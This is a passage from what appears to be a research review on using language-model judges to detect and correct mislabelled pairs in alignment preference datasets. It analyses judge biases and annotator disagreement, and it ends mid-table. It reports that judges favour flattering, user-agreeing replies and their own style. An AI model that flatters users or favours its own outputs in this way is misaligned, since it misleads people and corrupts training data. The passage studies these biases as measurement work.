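GPT-6 matches the labels best on mathematics and logic, and worst on chat. This is probably because a judge can work out by reasoning whether a proof is valid, but the choice between two chat replies depends partly on the labeler's taste, which it can't work out that way. This is a problem for cleaning Anthropic-HH, which is mostly chat.

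Judges have improved more on JudgeBench, which tests hard questions of correctness, than on RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 59.8% on JudgeBench and 86.7% on RewardBench. The model that judged PrefCleanBench was therefore not much better than chance on hard questions of correctness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol now score 93.1% on JudgeBench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge that Li and colleagues tested, scores 94.3% on RewardBench. Price still matters on JudgeBench, where Claude Sonnet 5 scores 88.9% and GPT-4.1 mini scores 64.0%.

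A judge's opinion on truthfulness is of little use unless the developer can supply a reference. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether 200 general-purpose answers contained made-up claims, without giving them any evidence. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56.0% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and JEV 53.5%, though their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. With the source document in the prompt, agreement on summaries rose to about 69%.

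On some items, nearly every judge disagrees with the label. For each item, Li and colleagues counted how many of the 13 language-model judges other than GPT-6 contradicted the label. GPT-6 agreed with the label 99.7% of the time when none of them contradicted it, and 9.6% of the time when at least ten did. Either the judges make the same mistake on those disputed items, or the labels are wrong.

### What people decided when the judge and the label disagreed

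A benchmark score counts every disagreement with the label as the judge's mistake. To find out how often the label was wrong, Li and colleagues took 990 items that both JEV and GPT-6 had judged: 400 from RewardBench, 350 from JudgeBench and 240 from HaluEval. At least one judge disagreed with the label on 163 of them. The researchers added 20 controls on which both judges agreed with the label.

One team member reviewed all 183 items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. For a pair, the reviewer could pick a winner, call both responses acceptable, call neither acceptable, or decline to decide. They could use reference works, calculators and code, but not AI assistants. The plan called for a second person to review the items too, but the team used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. One of the paper's authors settled the 39 items where the two reviews differed.

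The table below regroups the published counts by judge to show what would have happened if these benchmarks had been datasets in need of cleaning. Each time the judge disagrees with a benchmark label, we count that label as flagged for correction. The RewardBench rows contain ranges because the published totals don't determine the result for every item.

| Benchmark | Judge | Flags | Label wrong | Label right | No clear answer |
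|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| HaluEval | JEV | 30 | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| RewardBench | GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 7–12 | 4–9 | 10 |
| RewardBench | JEV | 31 | 5–10 | 14–19 | 7 |
| JudgeBench | GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| JudgeBench | JEV | 75 | 1 | 60 | 14 |

On HaluEval, almost nine in ten of the labels GPT-6 flagged were wrong. Most of these wrong labels marked an answer as made up when the evidence supported it. On JudgeBench, only two of the 24 labels it flagged were wrong, and most of the rest were for pairs without a clear winner. JEV did much worse on JudgeBench, where flipping every label it disputed would have made 60 good labels wrong to correct one.

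GPT-6 scored higher on JudgeBench (93.1%) than on the HaluEval items (86.7%), but its flags were far more precise on HaluEval, where its score was low mainly because of wrong labels. A developer therefore can't determine how many flags to believe from a published accuracy figure alone, because that also depends on how many labels in the developer's own dataset are wrong.

Alignment datasets probably have more wrong labels than any of these benchmarks, so a larger share of the judge's flags should be correct. But careful readers also disagree most about chat. Before the author intervened, the team member and Claude Fable 5.1 had a kappa of 0.81 on the HaluEval items and 0.74 on JudgeBench, but only 0.29 on RewardBench. I would trust the RewardBench rows least, although they are the closest to Anthropic-HH.

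Li and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. Members of the research team made the final decisions, and they reviewed disputed items rather than a random sample. They confirmed the label on 18 of the 20 controls and found no clear answer for the other two. Twenty controls are far too few to estimate how many wrong labels both judges had endorsed, and a cleaning run would leave all of those labels in place.

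### Expert judgement

Judges do much worse on questions that experts find hard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

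Usable labels were difficult to get. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion and that rested on a gap of at least two points. They estimate that another expert would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

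The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

Part of the failure occurred because the judges dwelt on how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs written for the same question, they relied on this criterion in 42% of their explanations. When Baig and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. They report that Fable 5 was 69% accurate on the 74 pairs that came from different questions.

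A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that both the researchers and Fable 5 were handicapped. The researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection is fair, but a judge cleaning a dataset usually works under the same conditions.

Using a judge with 60% accuracy to clean a dataset would do more harm than good. If experts had labelled the dataset with 77% accuracy and the judge's mistakes were independent of theirs, only about 31% of the labels it flagged would actually be wrong. Flipping all the flagged labels would lower the dataset's accuracy from 77% to 60%.

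### Why a consistent bias is worse than random error

A judge's accuracy also doesn't show whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, the longer response is better in half of them, and annotators mislabelled 20% of each half at random. Two judges are each 90% accurate. One makes its 100 mistakes at random. The other has a length bias and makes all 100 on simple questions where a one-line answer is better than three paragraphs. Whichever judge is used, the developer removes every pair it flags as mislabelled.

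| | Before cleaning | Judge with random errors | Judge with length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs left | 1,000 | 740 | 740 |
| Wrong labels left | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of labels that favour the longer response | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Simple questions: labels for the short / long answer | 80 / 20 | 72 / 2 | 0 / 20 |

Both runs remove 180 of the 200 wrong labels and lose 80 correct ones, so they score the same on the usual measures. But on simple questions, the length-biased judge removes every correct label and keeps every wrong one. This leaves 20 simple questions in the training data, all with labels that favor the padded answer. If the developer flips the flagged labels instead of removing them, that number rises to 100.

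Correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a judge's random mistakes but not its consistent ones, and the same is true of annotators' mistakes. When the judge's mistakes consistently favor longer responses, the trained model can learn to answer at length, even on prompts very different from those in the dataset. For each bias below, it is therefore worth asking which correct labels the judge would dispute, because cleaning would remove what the model could have learned from them.

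### Position

Position bias is the easiest of these biases to neutralise. Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 open-weight judges while they ran, and found pathways in the networks that carry position bias and could be switched off. It is less clear why training produces these pathways.

The strongest judges now show little position bias on ordinary tasks. When Li and colleagues reversed the two responses, GPT-6 changed its verdict on 1.5% of RewardBench pairs and 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs, while JEV changed its verdict on 3.7% and 11.1%. GPT-4.1 mini strongly favoured the first response. It chose whichever came first in both orders on 83 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and whichever came second on only 16. The bias also reappears when the judgement is hard. On research proposals, Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order moved models' stated probabilities by as much as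 25 percentage points.

Position bias can lead the judge to overturn a correct label when the two responses are close in quality and the chosen one is in the position the judge favours less. Shuffling the order of the responses turns this bias into random error, so the trained model can't learn a rule from it. Judging each pair in both orders removes most of the error the bias still causes.

A developer could skip the second call and ignore verdicts that the judge isn't sure of with GPT-6, but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the study, none of GPT-6's reversals had a confidence of 90% or more, compared with 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

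### Length

A longer answer often covers more, so length and quality are correlated in much of the data that judges learn from. Length bias probably arises because models come to treat length as a sign of completeness even when the extra words add nothing, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests.

To isolate the effect, they had a model rewrite answers to strengthen a single feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. They then compared the choices of three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with the majority vote of three people. The judges differed most from the human votes on length and vagueness.

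In 2026 the best judges show little bias toward longer responses, at least on standard benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that among RewardBench pairs of clearly different length, the better response was the longer one 49.9% of the time, and GPT-6 chose the longer one 49.4% of the time. GPT-6 also did no worse when the rejected response was more than twice as long as the preferred one. Their prompt told judges not to prefer a response merely for its length or confident style, but they didn't test GPT-6 without that instruction, so it's unclear whether it made a difference.

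Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 smaller open-weight models as judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the better answer looks worse, and 72% of them scored below chance. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. Length doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the judges still scored only 48.2% on a subset that the researchers had balanced for length.

A judge biased toward longer replies disputes labels that favor short ones, such as a one-sentence answer to a yes-or-no question. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that length alone predicts people's choices in Anthropic-HH no better than chance, so this bias would not make a judge more accurate on that dataset and would lead it to contradict many sound labels.

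Their own remedy is to ignore the judge's verdict and train a small classifier on its internal activations, using some pairs with trusted human labels. On LLMBar this raised accuracy from 45.6% to 84.6%, and accuracy was still 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. Evidently the judges' activations encoded which answer was better even when their verdicts were wrong. But the method needs access to the model's internals, and it helps only on datasets where surface features mislead. On pairs from Anthropic-HH the classifier got 55.5%, less than the 58.2% that the same judges reached when given each pair in both orders. On PKU-SafeRLHF the classifier gained about four points.

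### Style and formatting

Bullet points and technical vocabulary can make an answer look more expert without making it more useful. Part of the preference for such answers comes from people. In 2,500 training pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other had none. Reward models trained on such data preferred the list version of the same content in 89.5% of tests. People also liked many of those lists, so the reward models conflicted with human votes less often over formatting than over jargon or vagueness, where they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

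RM-Bench is a more current test that presents each answer as concise text, detailed plain text and detailed Markdown. The table shows how accuracy changes when the worse answer is the more elaborate one.

| Judge | Both answers in the same style | Worse answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, all subjects | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, chat only | 86.8% | 77.4% |
| JEV, all subjects | 85.4% | 76.6% |
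| Skywork-Reward-V2 (a reward model), all subjects | 87.3% | 70.6% |

GPT-6's accuracy falls by more than nine points on chat, although it barely changes overall. The chat row is less certain than the others because it is based on 318 judgements per column and a single presentation order. The drop is still plausible. A judge can work out the answer to a mathematics problem and ignore the presentation, but when two chat replies are similar in substance, presentation is a large part of what's left to compare.

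The judge may wrongly change correct labels that prefer a plain paragraph to a needless list, or one specific claim to five vague ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example of a specific and a vague response to a question about the benefits of exercise. The specific response explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one says only that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

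They also tried to correct reward models by adding training pairs in which the artificially inflated version is the rejected response. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% of tests to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people chose the inflated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The improvement is modest, and a developer who uses a commercial judge can't retrain it. Removing the Markdown from both responses before judging is easy, but it leaves the padding in place and hides formatting that the user may have asked for.

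### Agreement with the user

Judges also favour replies that flatter users or endorse their opinions. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions with an opinion built in, such as whether modern art isn't just lazy compared to classical techniques, and produced more and less flattering versions of the same reply. The three judges picked the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

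This may again come from human choices in the training data, since annotators sometimes reward a reply for agreeing with them. But the judges show a strong preference where people were evenly split. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and I know of no equivalent measurement for GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

Of the judge's biases, a preference for flattery could do the most harm in an alignment dataset. A judge with this bias disputes labels that favour replies correcting a user's false premise or declining to praise weak work. Developers collect preference data partly to teach that behaviour, and a cleaning run could remove examples of it while every summary statistic improves.

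Reward models can be retrained on inflated examples here too, with the same limits. For a commercial judge, a developer could have another model restate the user's opinion as a neutral question before the judge sees it. Nobody in these studies tried that, and it may make a reply that sensibly addresses the user's opinion seem off topic.

### The judge's own style of writing

Researchers have suspected since 2023 that language models favour text written by themselves or by closely related models. A plausible explanation is that such text is highly predictable to the judge, which may mistake familiarity for quality. Li and colleagues list self-preference among the documented biases of earlier judges but didn't measure it in the 2026 models. Accuracy on JudgeBench can't reveal it either, because the same model wrote both answers in each pair.

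A judge's bias towards its own outputs could matter more in UltraFeedback than in Anthropic-HH. Both replies in Anthropic-HH came from the model that the worker was chatting with, so the bias is unlikely to favour one over the other. UltraFeedback draws its responses from 17 models. A judge related to one of them could dispute correct labels that favour the others, and a model trained on the changed labels would learn to imitate models related to the judge.

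The standard precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the responses. This is hard when 17 models wrote them, and harder when the dataset doesn't record which model wrote each response. It also offers limited protection, because many developers train their models on the output of other developers' models. If the dataset names the model behind each response, comparing flag rates by model would at least show whether the judge is unusually lenient to one of them.

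### Forced choices between near-equal responses

Li and colleagues told their judges to choose A or B, with no option for a tie. The human adjudicators could decline to pick, and 36 of the 183 items ended up without a clear answer. Those 36 items accounted for 28 of GPT-6's 82 flags, about a third. Of the 15 JudgeBench pairs where GPT-6 and JEV both contradicted the label, six had two acceptable responses, two had none, and two could not be decided.

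When a judge must choose between two equally good responses, even a small bias can decide the result. The judge's other biases have most of their influence in these cases. A slight preference for bullet points won't make a bad answer win, but it can decide a thousand near-ties in the same direction. The labels it overturns were never clearly right or wrong, but replacing them still does harm because it introduces a consistent bias where the annotators' arbitrary choices probably varied.

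Allowing ties helps, but only as often as the judge declares them. Another option is to flag a pair only when the judge reports high confidence. A 90% threshold would have stopped 59% of GPT-6's apparent errors on single RewardBench calls and 75% on JudgeBench. It works poorly for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it would have stopped only 47% of errors on RewardBench and 32% on JudgeBench.

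## When disagreement is not a labelling mistake

Calling a label wrong assumes that one of the two responses is better for every reader. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the same assumption, because its hidden reward does not depend on the reader.

The 25% error rate implied by 63% agreement on Anthropic-HH depends on the assumption that disagreement comes from labelling mistakes. Agreement rates can't show whether that assumption holds, because agreement would also be about 63% if nobody made any mistakes and every pair split readers 75 to 25. Every flag would then mark a pair where the judge agreed with some readers and disagreed with others, rather than a wrong label.

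### Four reasons for a flag

Datasets with several annotators per pair show what people disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and the unfiltered version of HelpSteer2. Not counting pairs on which nobody felt strongly, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

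The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or considered less serious, were a likely cause in only 14% and 24%.

The table separates four situations that produce the same flag. The first example comes from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Zhang and colleagues.

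| Situation | Example | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator gives a reply that only repeats the user's prompt 47 out of 100, and on another occasion gives it 1 | If the label favours that reply, it is probably wrong |
| Ambiguous prompt | A user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One reply describes the server, and the other shows a database command line | The judge understood the request differently |
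| Different criteria | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply takes 356 words and the other 53 | The judge and the annotator want different amounts of detail |
| Different values | A user wants ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One reply refuses and the other joins in | The judge and the annotator disagree about how cautious an assistant should be |

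The judge's verdict doesn't show whether annotators disagreed about a pair. Using a standard judge prompt from Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it named a winner slightly less often when annotators were divided (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

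The judge also tended to favour certain kinds of reply. When annotators were divided over whether to comply or refuse, it preferred the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For underspecified prompts, it scored replies that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and replies that asked for clarification 6.94. A developer who wants a cautious assistant that asks questions could therefore lose many of the labels that teach this behaviour. These results are from 2024, and newer judges may have different tendencies.

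### The same pairs with different annotators

Each MultiPref pair has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers gave the same answer and so did both experts. Even on these relatively easy pairs, the two groups gave different answers 23.6% of the time. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other cases of disagreement one group called a tie. Across the full dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

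Jha also ran three open-weight judges, two Qwen models and one Gemma model, on 2,500 pairs each. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict after the responses were swapped, it agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. When all pairs are counted, the gap falls to between two and four points and is no longer clearly different from zero for two of the judges. These judges are also weak, reversing their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order changed. Still, a developer who paid for expert labels and cleaned them with such a judge might move the dataset back towards the crowd's preferences.

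The choice of annotators matters, and so does the wording of the task. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 items from Anthropic-HH, split evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness. Two students labelled each item. They compared the two responses directly and, at a different time, rated each response separately from 1 to 5.

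In the direct comparison, the two students picked opposite winners on 19% of items. More surprisingly, on 12% of items, the same student picked one response in the direct comparison but gave the other a higher rating when rating them separately.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found very few pairs that were ambiguous for everyone and that a developer could therefore find once and set aside. The sets of items on which students strongly disagreed in the two formats had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap between the items that divided students and those that divided language models was below 0.07. Current judges might do better, because the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters and the researchers inferred most of the models' preferences from how predictable each response was to the model. The result is still a reason not to use disagreement between models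 as a guide to where people disagree.

### Agreeing on the qualities but not on the winner

Two judges can largely agree on how two responses differ and still choose different winners. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 language models judged 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 sources. For each pair, the models chose a winner and decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. The comparison of attributes used only judgements that stayed the same when the order of the responses changed. After the researchers excluded two judges with severe position bias, they found that judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes.

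In one pair, both responses were home-workout plans. Nineteen judges split 11 to 8 over which was better, but all 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent answer found plan A more insightful. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 disputed pairs. They agreed on which response was better 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time.

Cao and colleagues model each judge's choice as a weighted sum of its attribute judgements:

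$$P(\text{judge picks A}) \approx \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Let d be +1 if response A has more of attribute k and −1 if B does. The weight w measures how strongly that attribute affects the judge's choice, and b is a constant. For the workout plans, a judge with a weight of 1 on insight and 0.5 on specificity would pick A with probability σ(1 − 0.5) = 62%. A judge with those weights swapped would pick A with probability 38%, even though neither judge has misread anything.

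Datasets also differ in which qualities their labels favour. Longer answers tend to be preferred in the Nectar dataset and rejected in PPE Best-of-K, so no single weighting of these qualities suits both.

Disagreements about facts are an exception. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful. In many of these factual disagreements, at least one judge is probably wrong, and a reference source can often settle the question.

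### People who disagree with themselves

A developer could try removing unreliable annotators instead of overruling individual labels. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, they found 44 cases where someone gave two identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart out of 100.

They judged that in 25 of these cases the exchange gave the annotator no basis for a preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the reply could reasonably be judged in more than one way. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive another. Only four cases looked like slips. If a preference label rests on a passing impression, a judge's disagreement doesn't show that the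 label is a mistake, though such a label is still of little use.

The filtering experiment used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts. People with above-average variation by this measure gave harm scores about 13 points lower, so removing them makes the labels stricter.

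According to the abstract, this filtering reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulation, which used five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when annotators were drawn only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, filtering changed 11.3% of verdicts. The two counts total 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the abstract's figure.

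The prompts were written to range from benign to clearly harmful, so someone who distinguishes a mild question about self-harm from a dangerous one may look less consistent on this measure than someone who gives both an 80. The filter may therefore remove thoughtful, lenient readers along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't single out one social group, but it does reduce the share of lenient views. They didn't test whether filtering produces better reward models.

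### The case for a consistent judge

One PluriHarms annotator gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100, and gave a reworded version of the same request a 0. On prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. These contradictions support the view that a judge with clear criteria will apply the intended standard more evenly than hurried annotators, because it can apply the same instructions to every pair and doesn't get tired.

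*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect models to be good at estimating what other people think. A person's life shapes both whom they know and how they interpret others, so errors from the two tend to reinforce each other. A model's corresponding errors come from different stages of training and may partly cancel. This argument is not a measurement of how well models do.

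However, clear criteria don't guarantee that a judge will apply the intended standard. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on historical Polish, five current models applied the same written criterion for prejudice to 301 passages, and the share they called prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. Amending the criterion changed each judge's rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the choice of judge mattered far more than the change in wording. There were too few human labels to tell which judge was closest to the intended meaning.

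A judge's answers can also change with details unrelated to the criteria. When Jha changed only the output format, from a structured record to a bare number, one judge gave the same answer on 47.2% of 500 pairs. A developer can keep the results consistent by using one format for a whole run, but that doesn't show that they are correct.

### The minority-view objection

Critics object that cleaning replaces people's preferences with the judge's and removes minority views. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may "remove minority viewpoints".

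If 1,000 similar pairs are each labelled by one person, and 70% of people prefer the short answer while 30% prefer the long one, the 300 labels for the long answer are not mistakes. A judge that always prefers the short answer would still flag them, and removing them would leave 700 unanimous labels. Training on the original data would produce a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference. Training on the cleaned data would keep widening the gap. The 30% flag rate would not look unusual, since GPT-4 flagged a similar 27.5% on Anthropic-HH in CHH-RLHF.

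One reply is that ordinary training already favours the majority. A model trained on either the original or the cleaned labels learns to prefer short answers, and cleaning only makes it more certain. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models trained on uncleaned labels preferred one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed, so the minority view was already losing most of its influence without cleaning.

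That reply fails when the judge doesn't share the majority's preference. If it always prefers the long answer, it flags 700 labels, and every label in the cleaned data then favours the answer that 30% of people preferred. Real judges can be this one-sided. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a large gap between judges and people in a tiny sample of 30 pairs that differed in style. The two people chose the version with Markdown formatting 63% and 50% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it almost every time.

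Asking a judge to represent a particular group doesn't reliably align it with that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested judges with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. The profiles brought judges closer to some groups' opinions but moved them further from others', especially those of minority groups.

None of these studies cleaned a dataset and then checked whose labels had been removed, so the size of the loss is unknown. The case for using a judge is strongest for careless errors and for questions with a checkable answer. For style, caution and values, the evidence favours the objection, because judges disagree widely on these and a written standard doesn't resolve their disagreement.

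### Choices to make before cleaning

The dataset's own instructions, unlike one generic prompt, at least give the judge the right standard. Different judges can interpret the same instructions differently, so a developer should also test several on a sample of trusted labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) recommends comparing each judge's biases as well as its overall accuracy.

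*JudgeProfile* adapts a judge more directly. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgements and learned new weights for them from a dataset's labels, which raised average agreement on unseen pairs from 66.48% to 71.97%. In tests on three datasets, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels. The adapted judge follows the annotators' usual priorities instead of its own, but it will still dispute labels from annotators whose priorities are unusual.

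Before cleaning a dataset, developers should also sort its pairs by how objective the comparison is. People can check a flag on a calculation or a sourced fact, but a flag on two poems mostly reflects the judge's preferences.

Automatic methods aren't yet good enough at identifying the pairs people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. Their best versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at separating strongly divided pairs from agreed ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored below 0.5. A more practical approach is to have several people label a sample of each type of prompt and measure how often they disagree. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a small human test of this kind to separate ambiguity in the task from random error.

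Individual votes are worth keeping because they affect how a flag should be interpreted. The table assumes that each pair has a right answer, that each annotator is right 80% of the time, that the judge is right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Votes for the recorded label | Chance the label is wrong | Chance after the judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 20% | 69% |
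| 3–2 | 20% | 69% |
| 4–1 | 1.5% | 12% |
| 5–0 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

A 3–2 majority is no stronger evidence than a single label, while a unanimous vote of five should usually outweigh the judge. If the pair has no right answer, the 3–2 split is useful because it shows that readers differ. A dataset that stores only the winner doesn't record whether the vote was split or unanimous.

Votes with annotator identities can also show who is reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and the true preference together, giving more weight to people whose votes match the inferred preference. But someone who consistently holds a minority preference would look unreliable under this method. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic disagreement from random variation, and a developer can do the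 same by checking whether a dissenter keeps making the same kind of choice.

Many datasets don't show whether annotators disagreed about a pair. The standard release of HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, although Zhang and colleagues later published the individual annotations. In Anthropic-HH, each label records one worker's choice, so a developer who wants to know whether readers disagree about a flagged pair has to ask more people.

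## Choosing whether to remove, flip or down-weight flagged pairs

In PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li test the two simplest policies for handling pairs that the judge flags. LLM-Judge-R removes every flagged pair, and LLM-Judge-F flips each one by swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

Flipping every flagged pair replaces the annotators' labels with the judge's. A label stays if the judge prefers the chosen response and is flipped if the judge prefers the rejected one, so it always ends up matching the judge's preference. The annotators' labels matter only where the judge declares a tie. A developer who plans to flip every flagged pair could have used the judge to label the dataset in the first place, as *Constitutional AI* did for harmlessness.

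Removal uses both opinions, because a pair stays only if the judge and the annotator agree on it (ties aside).

### The arithmetic when mistakes are independent

Suppose that the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotators' and that there are no ties. If the label error rate is e and the judge's accuracy is a, every pair falls into one of four groups. The last column gives the number of pairs in each group for 10,000 pairs with e = 0.25 and a = 0.80.

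| Label | Judge | Flagged? | Share of pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | (1 − e)a | 6,000 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | ea | 2,000 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | (1 − e)(1 − a) | 1,500 |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | e(1 − a) | 500 |

The quantities a developer cares about follow from these four:

$$\text{flag rate} = ea + (1-e)(1-a)$$

$$\text{flag precision} = \frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

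$$\text{error after flipping} = (1-e)(1-a) + e(1-a) = 1-a$$

$$\text{error after removal} = \frac{e(1-a)}{e(1-a) + (1-e)a}$$

In the example, the judge flags 3,500 pairs, and 2,000 of those flags are right (57%). Flipping all the flagged pairs corrects 2,000 labels but makes 1,500 correct ones wrong, which leaves 20% of the 10,000 labels wrong. Removing them leaves 6,500 pairs, of which 500 (7.7%) are wrong.

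The formula for flipping doesn't include the original error rate because the new labels are the judge's. Flipping therefore helps only if a > 1 − e, meaning the judge is more accurate than the existing labels. This is true exactly when more than half of the flags are right.

Removing flagged pairs lowers the error rate whenever the judge does better than chance, but it leaves less data for training. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) offers a way to weigh these two effects. It studies a simplified model in which a random share ε of the labels is reversed, and proves that the trained model's shortfall is at most proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n) for n pairs. By that measure, n noisy pairs are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. The bound assumes the paper's training method and random errors, so the last three columns below are only a rough guide.

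| e | a | Flags | Flags that are right | Wrong after flipping | Wrong after removal | Value untouched | Value flipped | Value after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 3,500 | 57% | 20% | 7.7% | 2,500 | 3,600 | 4,650 |
| 25% | 90% | 3,000 | 75% | 10% | 3.6% | 2,500 | 6,400 | 6,040 |
| 10% | 80% | 2,600 | 31% | 20% | 2.7% | 6,400 | 3,600 | 6,620 |
| 10% | 90% | 1,800 | 50% | 10% | 1.2% | 6,400 | 6,400 | 7,800 |
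| 10% | 60% | 4,200 | 14% | 40% | 6.9% | 6,400 | 400 | 4,310 |

Removal beats flipping in the first row because the flagged pairs contain so little information. After a flip, 2,000 of the 3,500 labels are right and 1,500 are wrong. Together they carry about as much information as 71 clean pairs, so training on them at full weight mostly adds noise. Even removal can do harm when the judge is weak. In the last row, it lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.9% but discards 42% of the data.

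On this measure, flipping a batch of flagged pairs works better than removing it once roughly 70–75% of the flags are right. Reviewers upheld 28 of 32 GPT-6 Astra flags on HaluEval, which is above that threshold, but at most 12 of 26 on RewardBench, which is below it. This suggests flipping flagged labels that record whether a source supports an answer, and removing flagged pairs of ordinary chat.

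### Mistakes that the judge and the annotators share

It is optimistic to assume that the judge's errors are independent of the labelling errors. A confident falsehood can fool both a crowdworker and a language model, and a GPT-4 judge is likely to repeat GPT-4's own labelling errors in UltraFeedback. If e is the label error rate, a is the judge's accuracy, and s is the share of pairs that both the label and the judge get wrong, then the flag rate is e + (1 − a) − 2s, and the label error rate after removing flagged pairs is s/(a − e + 2s).

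The judge might repeat half of the annotators' 2,500 mistakes instead of a fifth, with e still at 0.25 and a still at 0.80.

| | Independent mistakes | Half of the label errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 3,500 | 2,000 |
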